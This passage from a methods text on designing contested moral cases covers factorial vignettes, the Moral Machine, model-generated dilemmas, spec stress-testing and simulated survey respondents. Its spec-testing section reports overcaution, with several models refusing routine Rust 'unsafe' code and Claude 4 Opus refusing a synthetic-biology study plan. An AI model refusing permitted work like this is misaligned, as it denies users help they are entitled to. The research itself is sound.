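The other case in the pair replaces "and I will tell her before I do" with "and I will not tell her", and keeps every other word the same. If 45% of respondents accept helping with the open version and 20% with the secret one (invented numbers), secrecy explains the 25-point difference, apart from any part due to chance.

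A graded series moves one dimension through several steps, to show where verdicts change. For danger, the parent might write that:

1. the girl is behaving as usual;
2. she has been withdrawn for a month;
3. she has been withdrawn for a month, and a friend's mother has heard that she chats online with someone she has never met;
4. the friend's mother has also heard that this person is an adult;
5. the friend's mother has also heard that this adult has asked to meet her.

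These steps are in order but not equally spaced, so if a respondent's verdict changes between steps 3 and 4, placing the boundary at 3.5 would be meaningless. Age is easier to work with because it has a real unit. A researcher can start with widely spaced ages and add ages in between where verdicts change, or choose each new case based on the respondent's earlier answers.

Each minimal pair measures the effect of a feature in only one setting. If an adult stranger has asked to meet a nine-year-old, perhaps 96% of people would accept an open search and 94% a secret one. Secrecy then makes a difference of 2 points in this pair and 25 in another, so neither figure can be treated as the effect of secrecy in general.

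### Crossing the dimensions

Survey researchers deal with this by using factorial vignettes. A vignette is a short description of a situation, and in a factorial design the researcher gives each dimension a few possible levels and combines every level with every other. The parent's request might have these:

| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Child's age | 9; 12; 15 |
| Evidence of danger | none; withdrawn for a month; an adult stranger has asked to meet |
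| Secrecy | the parent will tell the child; the parent will not |
| Intrusiveness | see the list of contacts; read one conversation; read everything |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 cases. Half the cases at every age involve secrecy, so age and secrecy are not correlated as they tend to be in real requests. No respondent has to judge all 54. If each person judges a random dozen, 225 people supply an average of 50 verdicts per case.

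The 54 cases include 27 minimal pairs for secrecy, one for each combination of the other three dimensions. The overall effect of secrecy is the average difference across those pairs:

*E* = (1/27) × Σ [*p*(*c*, open) − *p*(*c*, secret)]

Here *c* is a combination of age, danger and intrusiveness, *p* is the acceptance share, and the sum runs over all 27 combinations. Researchers call *E* an average marginal component effect. The estimate of *E* is precise because it uses all 2,700 verdicts, half on each side of the comparison. The same verdicts also provide estimates of the effects of the other three dimensions.

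The average can hide differences between pairs, though. If secrecy makes a difference of 25 points in some pairs and 2 in others, it interacts with another dimension, meaning its effect depends on that dimension's level. For example, respondents may care about secrecy only when there is little danger, and trade-offs like this determine the shape of the value boundary.

The number of cases grows quickly. Two more dimensions with three levels each would turn 54 cases into 486. A researcher can instead choose a balanced fraction. The table below does this for the parent's request, giving the level of intrusiveness to use with each combination of age and danger:

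| | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of danger | Contacts | One conversation | Everything |
| Withdrawn | One conversation | Everything | Contacts |
| Stranger asks to meet | Everything | Contacts | One conversation |

With an open and a secret version of each cell, this makes 18 cases instead of 54. Each level of intrusiveness appears once in every row and column, so the researcher can estimate the average effect of each dimension, but only by assuming that age, danger and intrusiveness do not interact.

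Suppose that assumption is wrong. Respondents don't care how much the parent reads, and 80% accept each case, except that only 20% accept cases about a fifteen-year-old with no sign of danger. In the fraction, that combination appears only in cases where the parent reads everything. Average acceptance is therefore 80% for contacts, 80% for one conversation and 60% for everything, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that people object to parents reading everything. With all 54 cases, all three averages would be about 73%.

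This fraction still shows how secrecy interacts with each of the other dimensions, unless three or more dimensions interact at once. It would be a good choice for a study mainly about secrecy, but a bad one for finding out how much danger makes up for three more years of age. Drawing cases at random from all 54 avoids this problem, but each case then gets fewer verdicts.

### The Moral Machine

The largest factorial study of moral judgement used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

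In each dilemma, the car can stay on course or swerve, and its path determines which of two groups of up to five characters dies. Visitors judged dilemmas in sets of 13. One was completely random, and the other twelve included two on each of six dimensions: the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The dilemmas also varied in which group the car would spare by staying on course, whether one of the groups was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

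The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. One group always dies, so visitors spared the young about three times in four. Grouping 130 countries by their preferences produced three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in a "Southern" cluster made up largely of Latin American countries.

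Even this study was too small to measure opinion on particular cases. The twelve designed dilemmas came from about 26 million possibilities, so there were fewer than two decisions per possible dilemma on average, and the results are averages over very large numbers of different situations. The visitors also chose to take part. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

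Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the website gave visitors no way to say that a car should treat people equally. They asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program the cars, with a separate question for each dimension. Some participants had to choose between two groups, and others could also choose to treat both equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those who had to choose saved women, while 97.9% of those who were offered equal treatment chose it.

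In a reply published alongside the objection, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the two unequal options used the word "kill" and the equal one did not. They suggested that an option to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy, but fewer people would choose it. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% still chose equal treatment, but Awad and colleagues noted that support for it fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

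The reply also reports unpublished data from 585,531 visitors, who had used sliders to show how much each dimension should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common answer for gender and fitness, which agrees with Bigman and Gray. It was also the most common for social status, although the same visitors had tended to save higher-status characters in the dilemmas. For age, most visitors still favoured the young. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and people may not have moved it far.

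Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. Those visitors would, on average, spare young and old equally often. Even if everyone else always spared the young, a 49-point gap would require 49% of the decisions to come from people who favour the young, so at most 51% could come from people who ignore age. Yet about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The lack of an equality option therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two results. Either the website attracted different people, or many who endorse equality as a policy still save the child when they see the two groups.

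The objection carries over to the parent's request, where respondents need a third option besides helping and refusing, such as asking what has happened.

### Everyday rules and their exceptions

Studies of everyday cases can use far fewer participants than those that attract millions of visitors. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied when people think it is acceptable to jump a queue. They wrote 25 scenarios set at a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom, and assigned each participant to one of the three settings. They recruited 407 people and analysed answers from the 301 who passed an attention check. Participants judged whether the person in each scenario could go to the front, answering yes or no. They also rated how much better or worse off this would make the people involved, and what would happen if everyone in that situation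 did the same.

Acceptance varied by degrees from one scenario to the next. A rule such as "wait your turn unless you don't need the main service" could not explain this pattern, since it would produce near-unanimous answers in each scenario. The rating about everybody doing the same was the one most closely related to the verdicts. The researchers did not find in any of the 25 scenarios that verdicts depended on whether people gave their ratings before or after judging. But with only about 100 people per setting, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

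Some of these scenarios form minimal pairs, such as two airport travellers, one whose flight leaves in 20 minutes and one whose flight leaves in three hours. Others differ in several ways at once. A customer who has dropped a spoon has already queued and isn't buying anything, whereas a diabetic who urgently needs sugar has just arrived and wants to buy food. A difference between their acceptance shares could come from their need, whether they have already waited, or what they want at the counter.

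Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, came much closer to changing one feature at a time. They started from dilemmas that test a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang's leader when that is the only way to save hostages. GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each dilemma, which people then reviewed. One variant spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the respondent, so that "hostages" became "your family".

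The researchers gave 20 of these scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of a scenario and so couldn't compare versions. The share choosing to break the rule rose by 8.3 percentage points when the text spelled out the benefit, 10.5 when it described the suffering, and 12.2 when the victims were close to the respondent. Most of the 22 language models tested also shifted towards breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 points, but stating the benefit had the largest average effect on them.

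Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge two gaps in this design. Because they changed only one feature at a time, they could not study interactions, such as whether vivid suffering matters less when the victim is a relative. They also had no control variants with an irrelevant change, so some of the shift in judgements may come from the rewording itself.

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, chose variety over strict control. They took six actions that break a moral rule, including stealing, euthanasia and lying to comfort someone, and used GPT-4 and manual rewriting to produce 50 scenarios for each. Each of 101 participants judged 50 of the 300 scenarios, choosing whether to blame the person for the action, support them or do neither. In one scenario, a farmer shot a stranger who was walking towards his barn late at night. Of the 17 participants who judged it, 10 (59%)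 supported him, 4 (24%) were neutral and 3 (18%) blamed him. With so few judgements per scenario, the verdict on any one of them is very uncertain.

Since these scenarios differ in many details, the researchers had a language model list features that might explain the verdicts, such as explicit consent to euthanasia, and then estimated a weight for each. This system predicted the most common verdict in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the same language models predicted it directly. Varied scenarios like these can reveal features that nobody thought of in advance. Researchers should then write minimal pairs for a feature to confirm that it changes people's verdicts.

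### Faults to check for

The most common mistake, and an easy one to miss, is changing two features at once. If the parent says "I saw a message from a man asking to meet her", the danger has increased, but the parent has also already looked at the phone. The graded series above avoids this by having the news come from a friend's mother. Even changing one word may change other details that respondents imagine. If only the child's age changes, they may picture a nine-year-old using a family tablet but a fifteen-year-old with her own phone and a boyfriend. Stating in every version that the phone belongs to the child removes part of that difference.

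Loaded wording can have the same effect. A case that describes the parent as "snooping" in the secret version and "checking" in the open one varies the wording as well as the secrecy. Vivid language belongs in a study only when the researcher wants to measure its effect, as Sauter and Schirmer did.

Combining every level of each feature with every level of the others also produces cases that are hard to believe. For example, a parent who knows that an adult stranger has asked a nine-year-old to meet is unlikely to ask only how to see her list of contacts. Respondents may suspect that they have misunderstood the case, or make up a reason for the parent's request. If such cases are deleted, the remaining cases about strangers and young children all involve a more thorough search, so the two features again vary together. It is often better to adjust the levels, for example by replacing the list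 of contacts with the stranger's profile.

Respondents also fill in missing facts, and they don't all fill them in the same way. Before the main study, researchers can run a trial in which a few people read the case and describe what they pictured. If half of them assumed that the parents were separated and fighting over custody, the description should specify whether they are. It doesn't need to include every fact, since a long description hides the feature under study, but it should include any fact that changed verdicts in the trial.

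A set of contested cases also needs some clear ones as controls. Nearly everyone should accept helping a parent read a stranger's messages to a nine-year-old who has been told that the parent will read them, and nearly everyone should reject helping a parent who, out of curiosity, secretly reads a seventeen-year-old's messages to a counsellor. If a fifth of respondents answer either case differently, the text may be confusing or people may not be reading it. Inattention is common enough to matter. The queue-jumping study lost 106 of its 407 participants to an attention check, and Bigman and Gray excluded 647 of about 3,000 from their main study. A pair of cases that differs only in something irrelevant, such as the day of the week, is also useful. If that difference changes the acceptance share by five points, a five-point effect of secrecy is weak evidence that secrecy matters.

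## Generating and screening cases with language models

Writing variants of a seed case covers one situation thoroughly, but somebody has to find that situation first. A language model can quickly generate thousands of new situations, including conflicts that no log or forum contains. Most won't divide people, so the researcher needs a quick way to pick out promising ones before asking people about them.

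Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated more than 410,000 requests and looked for the ones that AI models answered most differently. They wanted to find faults in model specifications, which are developers' written statements of how their models should behave. Their method can also produce candidates for contested cases, though disagreement among models does not necessarily mean disagreement among people.

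### Forcing a trade-off

The researchers started from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, they asked a model to write a user question that an assistant could answer only by trading one value off against the other. For "task adherence" and "business optimization", the model wrote a request from a user who is about to present to the board and wants a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. For "responsible creativity" and "moral instruction", it wrote a request for a thrilling story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, without any moral lesson.

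Neutral questions often leave the assistant an easy way out. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite each question twice, leaning heavily towards one value and then towards the other. For the values of safety and privacy, the parent's request might come out like this:

- **Neutral:** My daughter is 15 and has been withdrawn for a month. Should I read her messages?
- **Towards safety:** Something is badly wrong with my 15-year-old and I need to get into her messages tonight. Tell me how, and don't lecture me about privacy.
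- **Towards privacy:** My husband wants to read our 15-year-old's messages. Help me make him see that we have no right to.

Rewriting tripled the number of questions, and more than 410,000 remained after the researchers discarded refusals and incomplete outputs. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of them. The researchers used several models because models differ in style and in the topics they tend to produce.

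The slanted versions are useful for testing whether a model's answers shift toward a user's strong preconceptions. The neutral version is better for collecting human verdicts, because the slanted ones change the parent's tone as well as the facts.

The refusals also leave some kinds of cases out of the data. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report that real biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented in theirs because safety measures blocked many attempts to write about them. The same could happen to versions of the parent's request that involve an adult stranger grooming the child, and the researcher would then have to write those by hand.

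### Scoring the models' answers

Twelve models answered the requests: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To measure how far apart the answers were, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus write a scale for each value, with seven possible ways of answering, from extremely opposing the value (0) to extremely favouring it (6). A model then matched each real answer to the closest point on each scale. The researchers used these scales because asking a model directly for a number often gave inconsistent scores.

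Every answer therefore has two scores, one for each value in the pair. The disagreement score of a request *x* is the larger of the two standard deviations:

*D*(*x*) = max(SD of the scores on value 1, SD of the scores on value 2)

Suppose six of the twelve models give the parent full instructions and score 6 on the safety scale, while the other six decline and score 2. The mean is 4 and every score is 2 away from it, so the standard deviation is 2.0. On the privacy scale, six models score 4 and six score 3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. *D* is the larger standard deviation, 2.0. If the safety scores had also been 4 and 3, *D* would have been 0.5.

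Zhang, Sleight and colleagues kept requests with a *D* of at least 1.5. A request can reach that threshold only if at least two models are three or more points apart, for example because one favours the value and the other opposes it. A single outlying model is rarely enough, since eleven models at 1 and one at 6 give a *D* of only 1.38. This helps when looking for real disagreement, because one odd answer may only reflect a fault in that model.

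The researchers also removed near-duplicates. They converted each request into an embedding and had a program choose requests one at a time, always taking the one farthest from those already chosen and stopping when the next was too close to them. They weighted the distances by disagreement, so the program tended to keep whichever of two similar requests divided the models more. This left 43,960 requests with high disagreement among all twelve models.

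A researcher building minimal pairs should remove near-duplicates from the seed cases before anyone writes the variants. The open and secret versions of the parent's request differ by only a few words, so a program that removes near-duplicates would probably delete one of them.

### What disagreement among models predicts

The researchers tested whether disagreement between models pointed to faults in a specification by checking the five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification. They sampled 1,000 requests at random from the whole pool, 1,000 with high disagreement among all twelve models, and 1,000 with high disagreement among the OpenAI models. An answer failed if at least two of three AI judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

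| | Random requests | High disagreement, all models | High disagreement, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most. If five models answer in very different ways, at least one would probably satisfy a clear specification. When all five fail, the specification may leave no acceptable answer. The researchers found that in some of these cases, helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the rule to "assume best intentions".

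This happened nearly five times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed, but it was still rare. In 17.9% of the high-disagreement requests, all five answers passed although they differed a lot. For example, when a user in a dangerous area asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and the judges found the answers compliant with or without these suggestions.

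The judges themselves often disagreed. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Any two of them agreed about 72% of the time on average, which is less impressive than it sounds, because judges who each flagged 40% of the answers at random would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement rises above chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

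κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

The results therefore depend a good deal on how one combines the judges' verdicts. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote and 49.4% of the time if a flag from any one judge was enough.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute most of the judges' disagreement to different interpretations of the specification. In one case, a user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. People would probably disagree about that curriculum too, so models might help find cases that divide people.

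### Do models disagree where people do?

The study collected no verdicts from the public, so it doesn't show whether people disagree about the same requests that models do. In some of its examples, models responded differently to requests that few people would disagree about if they understood them. One user asked for a snippet of code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust. This is a routine request, but several larger models refused it, apparently because of the word "unsafe". Claude 4 Opus refused to suggest a study plan for synthetic biology because of an extra safety filter that Claude 4 Sonnet did not have.

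The twelve models are also not independent respondents, since ten of them came from two companies. If the five Claude models score 2 on some value and the other seven models score 6, *D* is 1.97, so one company's policy is enough to make a request look contested.

Models can also give the same response to requests that divide people, and a screen that keeps only requests with high disagreement between models would discard them. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, though people disagree about whether an assistant should write such essays. Nearly all the models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested gave secular and self-expressive answers, so a request that sets family tradition against personal freedom could easily get the same answer from every model.

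Direct comparisons of models and people give mixed results. Items that are hard for people seem to be hard for models as well. The most encouraging comparison, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), covers 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts and disagreed with each other much more on those that had divided the human coders. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports a related pattern for a single AI judge on conversations that five people had labelled. On a yes-or-no version of the task, the judge's performance was 0.93 where all five people agreed, 0.80 where only a majority did, and about 0.76 where no label had a majority.

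Other results go against this. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), people and models judged whether passages contained moralising. The models agreed with each other on 43% of the moralising passages and 24% of the others, while people agreed with each other on 22% and 57%, respectively. The researchers suggest that models rely on surface cues and people pick up subtler cases. If so, a set of models might all miss a moral conflict that the parent's wording only implies.

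Adding more models doesn't necessarily bring their average score closer to human judgement. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares the average score of five AI judges with the average of two human raters. On subjective criteria, the AI average was further from the human average than a third person's score was. Averaging removed some of the judges' individual noise but kept the tendencies they shared.

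Most of this evidence is about labelling and scoring texts, which is quite different from deciding whether an assistant should help a parent read a child's messages. It justifies looking first at the requests on which models disagree, but it is too weak to justify calling those requests contested or discarding the rest.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used human ratings to check prompts generated by a language model. They took 5,692 existing prompts about AI risks and had DeepSeek-V3 write 11 variants of each, from completely benign (0.0) to unambiguously harmful (1.0). From the resulting 62,612 prompts, a program selected 150 that covered a wide range of harms and values, with 64% of them at levels 0.4 to 0.6. Then 100 people each rated all 150 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

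The model's levels were a useful but rough guide to the human ratings. The rank correlation between them was 0.59, so people often ordered individual prompts differently from the model. People disagreed with each other most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8, a range centred above the midpoint of the scale. A researcher who trusted the model and tested only prompts at 0.5 would have missed part of that range. The human ratings can't replace verdicts on what the assistant should do, because they measure a prompt's harmfulness, which is only one reason for helping or refusing.

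### Controversies from Wikipedia and panels of AI judges

Another way to find conflicts is to start from disputes people have already had. For *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) searched English Wikipedia for sections with headings such as "Criticism" and "Scandals". Google's open model Gemma 3 rated each issue's relevance to society, and the researchers used the ratings to remove sections that did not represent a divisive issue. Gemma then turned each remaining section into two opposing prompts. For example, one prompt asks the assistant to explain why sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the other asks why they are a necessary part of economic development.

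This produced 114,745 pairs, about a quarter of them on politics. Because they come from real disputes, they have an advantage over random pairs of values, many of which nobody has ever had to weigh against each other. However, a section headed "Criticism" shows only that somebody objected, not that opinion is evenly split or that the dispute is about values. Some topics, such as the quality of film remasters and a tax exemption for a Formula One race in India, may divide only a few enthusiasts.

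Gupta and colleagues measured whether a model keeps the same position when the prompt takes the other side. An AI judge scored each pair of answers from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement, and the researchers converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100. If a model refused both prompts, the pair got the full 2 points, so a model that refused everything would score 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 68.8 and GPT-5's chat model scored 19.5. These scores don't measure how people would judge either model's answers.

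VAL-Bench is therefore most useful as a source of topics. For example, an article on parental-control software might include a section of criticism, and the arguments there would suggest dimensions to vary. Someone would still need to turn the general dispute into a concrete request from a parent.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, put more effort into ensuring that each case contains a real conflict. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which he arranges in a circle so that neighbouring values support each other and distant ones tend to conflict. The four larger groups of values are openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence (roughly, concern for others). They paired values from different groups, which gave 132 pairs. For each pair, OpenAI models wrote about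 a dozen stories in which somebody facing a conflict between the two values asks for advice, along with a short answer for each side.

Three other AI judges would have been a stronger check than the one the researchers used, because GPT-5 both wrote scenarios and judged them, and the remaining judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, came from the same company. The questions they answered were well chosen, though:

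- Are both answers actual advice?
- Do the two sides genuinely conflict?
- Could a reasonable person defend either side about equally well?
- Is the wording balanced, or does it favour one side?

The judges also named the main value that each answer expressed. The researchers dropped any scenario in which a named value didn't match the intended one, which left 1,501 scenarios.

The question about balanced wording would reveal a fault that *D* can't. Suppose one answer to the parent includes "You have every right to keep her safe" and the other includes "It may be preferable to respect boundaries". More people may choose the first because it is better written. A judge can spot this, and a model can then rewrite the weaker answer before any respondent sees it.

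The judges can't establish that people actually divide over a scenario. A model can rate both sides of a conflict as equally defensible even when 90% of people would choose the same one. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked people to rate the reasoning in AI answers and the values those answers expressed, but not to choose between the two sides.

The same researchers also sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat and found a conflict between values in 25% of those that asked for personal advice. This figure again depends on a model's labels, but it suggests that such conflicts are common in these requests, though rare in WildChat as a whole.

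### Why simulated respondents are not a pilot

If language models could play the respondents, in addition to writing the cases, screening them and judging the answers, a pilot study would take minutes. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested this on surveys of American adults and found that the results were not good enough to replace human respondents.

The models had plenty of help in this test. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 played a "digital twin" of each real respondent, a simulated person with the same characteristics. It received the respondent's age, income, religion, voting history and other basic facts, plus 71 of their answers to an earlier survey about their political and social attitudes. GPT-5.1 added observations about what kind of person the respondent was likely to be. The twin then answered the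 survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view. Pew used this method to repeat three surveys from the first half of 2026. Because of the cost of running the model, it simulated only 6,700 of the 8,512 people who took the first survey.

Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. On about 28% of questions, the average difference was more than 15 points. An error of 12 points would turn an even split over the parent's request into 62% to 38%, making a case that a researcher wants look fairly settled.

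The average is only part of the problem. Here are the answers to a question about when abortion should be legal:

| | US adults | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

The simulation almost exactly matched the overall majority, with 62% on the "legal" side compared with 60% in the real survey. But no simulated respondent said abortion should always be illegal, and the share saying it should always be legal was nearly halved. Researchers looking for contested cases want to know about the people who hold these views. Across Pew Research Center's comparison, 47% of the simulated questions had at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose, which never happened in the human surveys.

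Real people were also about four times as likely as simulated respondents to choose "not sure" when the survey offered it. Simulated respondents would therefore be bad at showing that a case is borderline for many people, or that it lacks a detail they need. The simulation exaggerated some differences between groups as well. For example, 95% of simulated Republicans and people who lean Republican viewed Israel favourably, compared with 58% of real ones. If something similar happened with the parent's request, a mild difference between religious and secular parents could look like a deep division.

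Political surveys may be an unusually hard test of simulated respondents, because opinion moves with the news. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), President Trump's real approval rating fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the simulated rating was 46% both times. Views about a teenager's privacy probably change more slowly. Pew also acknowledges that asking a model for overall percentages tends to be more accurate than simulating people one by one, though this loses the individual answers that researchers need to compare groups.

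But Pew found that the errors were often unpredictable. The model somewhat overestimated how many people worried about the cost of healthcare and greatly underestimated how many worried about the price of electricity. The errors also varied by model. GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is, while Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate. A newly written case has no earlier survey to show which kind of error to expect. A researcher could find out only by asking people, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

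### A screening sequence

Models can still do most of the early work. A sensible order would be:

1. Have models from several companies write requests from pairs of values and from public controversies, and add real seed cases. Keep a note of the topics they refuse to write about, and write those by hand.
2. Remove near-duplicates before writing any minimal pairs.
3. Have AI judges from companies that did not write the case check that it is realistic, that the values conflict, and that the wording is balanced. Repair faulty cases where possible.
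4. Collect answers from a varied set of models and calculate *D*. Read the cases with high scores and set aside any that come from mistaken refusals or one company's policy.
5. Show people a sample of the cases with high scores and a random sample of the rest.

The random sample in the last step is easy to leave out, because it spends money on cases that the models have already rejected. Without it, nobody can tell what the model screen has missed. Suppose a researcher starts with 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 pass the model screen. The pilot takes 100 from each side, gets fifty verdicts on every case, and counts a case as divided if between 40% and 60% of people accept it. With invented results:

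| | All cases | Cases in the pilot | Divided people | Estimated total that divide people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the model screen | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 400 |
| Rejected | 9,000 | 100 | 10 | 900 |

Cases that pass the model screen are four times as likely to divide people, so screening saves a lot of effort. But it also misses more than two thirds of the cases that divide people. The estimate for the rejected cases is rough, since 10 divided cases in a sample of 100 is compatible with a total of about 500 to nearly 1,600. Even the low end is more than the screen found.

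The pilot needs 10,000 verdicts, which 500 people can supply by judging 20 cases each. These participants should resemble the people whose judgements the main study is about, and they need a way to say that they are unsure or that a detail is missing. If the rejected cases that divide participants have something in common, such as a conflict between religious duty and personal freedom, the researcher can test more rejected cases of that kind next.

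## Choosing what to ask: verdicts, rankings, criteria or reasons

Once a researcher has cases that seem to divide people, the next decision is what to ask about them. A researcher could put the request about the withdrawn fifteen-year-old, whose parent wants to read all her messages in secret, to the same person in four ways:

| Form | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Is it acceptable for the assistant to explain how to do this? | No. |
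| Ranking | Order these responses from best to worst: explain how, decline, suggest talking to her first, ask what has happened. | Ask, suggest talking, decline, explain. |
| Criteria | What should a good response do or avoid, and how much does each point matter, from −10 to 10? | "Ask whether she might harm herself": +9. "Explain how to hide the search": −6. |
| Interview | What should the assistant pay attention to here, and why? | "My mother read my diary at that age, and I stopped telling her things." |

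### Verdicts and rankings

A verdict takes the least time and is the only one of these answers that directly gives the acceptance share, but it doesn't give the reason. One person may reject the search because they think secrecy is unfair to the girl, and another because they doubt the search will find anything. A scale from 1 to 5 also records how strongly people feel, but the researcher then has to decide which scores count as acceptance.

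A ranking takes longer because the respondent has to read several responses, but it yields more comparisons (six pairs from four responses). Ranking is also closer to the choice a developer faces, since the assistant has to give the parent some response.

However, a ranking doesn't show whether any of the responses is acceptable. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents rank explaining above declining. All 100 might find both responses acceptable and simply prefer one. Or the 60 might think that declining abandons a worried parent, while the other 40 think that explaining betrays the girl. The rankings would be identical, but only in the second situation would many people reject whichever response was chosen. A ranking may also show little about values if the candidate responses are too similar, as they often are when one model writes them all.

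### "It depends" and "I can't decide"

As with the Moral Machine, a missing option can distort the results. For the parent's request, adding two separate answers is more useful than adding a single "not sure". "It depends on something I haven't been told" suggests that the case is underdescribed, while "I understand the case but can't decide" suggests that it is borderline for that person.

Here are invented answers from 100 people, first with two options and then with four:

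| | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 50 | 22 |
| Unacceptable | 50 | 24 |
| It depends | – | 38 |
| Can't decide | – | 16 |

Researchers should ask anyone who chooses "it depends" what it depends on. Suppose 30 of the 38 want to know whether the girl has talked about harming herself. If told that she hasn't, 26 of the 30 reject the search, but if told that she has, 28 accept it. Much of the apparent disagreement over privacy then came from a detail missing from the case description.

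The extra options give people an easy way to avoid a hard question. "It depends" is less of a shortcut if people have to name the missing detail, and those who can't decide can still say which way they lean. The researcher should report all four shares, because an acceptance share of 22% on its own would look like overwhelming rejection, when only 24% rejected the search.

### What paired choices miss

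Many studies of moral judgement show people two options and record which one they choose. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed people while they chose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, to see how they reached their decisions.

The 20 participants, all in the United States, imagined that they were community members of a hospital committee. They first said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients three times and explained their reasoning. Each profile gave the years of life the patient would probably gain, their number of dependents, level of obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. In the first pair, two features that the participant had called relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs were the same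 for everyone and split the group 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

Researchers often use choices like these to estimate a weight for each feature. In the simplest model, a patient's score is

*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

where each *x* is the value of a feature and each *w* is its weight. The model predicts that the person will choose the patient with the higher *U*. It assumes that every extra dependent adds the same amount, and that the weight of dependents is the same whatever the other features are.

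Ten of the 20 participants reasoned in ways that break these assumptions, using thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per unit can't express. One cared whether a patient had any dependents, but saw no difference between one and two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two thought that child dependents mattered only when the children, or the patient, were young.

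A respondent could reason about the parent's request in the same way. The child's age might matter a great deal to her, but not at all once an adult stranger has asked to meet the child. A model with one fixed weight for age would misrepresent her judgement in both situations.

This is partly a fault of the model and the choice of cases. With enough choices and enough values of each feature, a researcher could fit a model that includes thresholds and interactions. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), which derived priority weights for patients from paired choices, acknowledges that features such as age would need more than the two values it tested. With only two values, a researcher can't tell a threshold from a steady change. Even with better data, a researcher has to know which thresholds to look for, and people often mention them unprompted in interviews.

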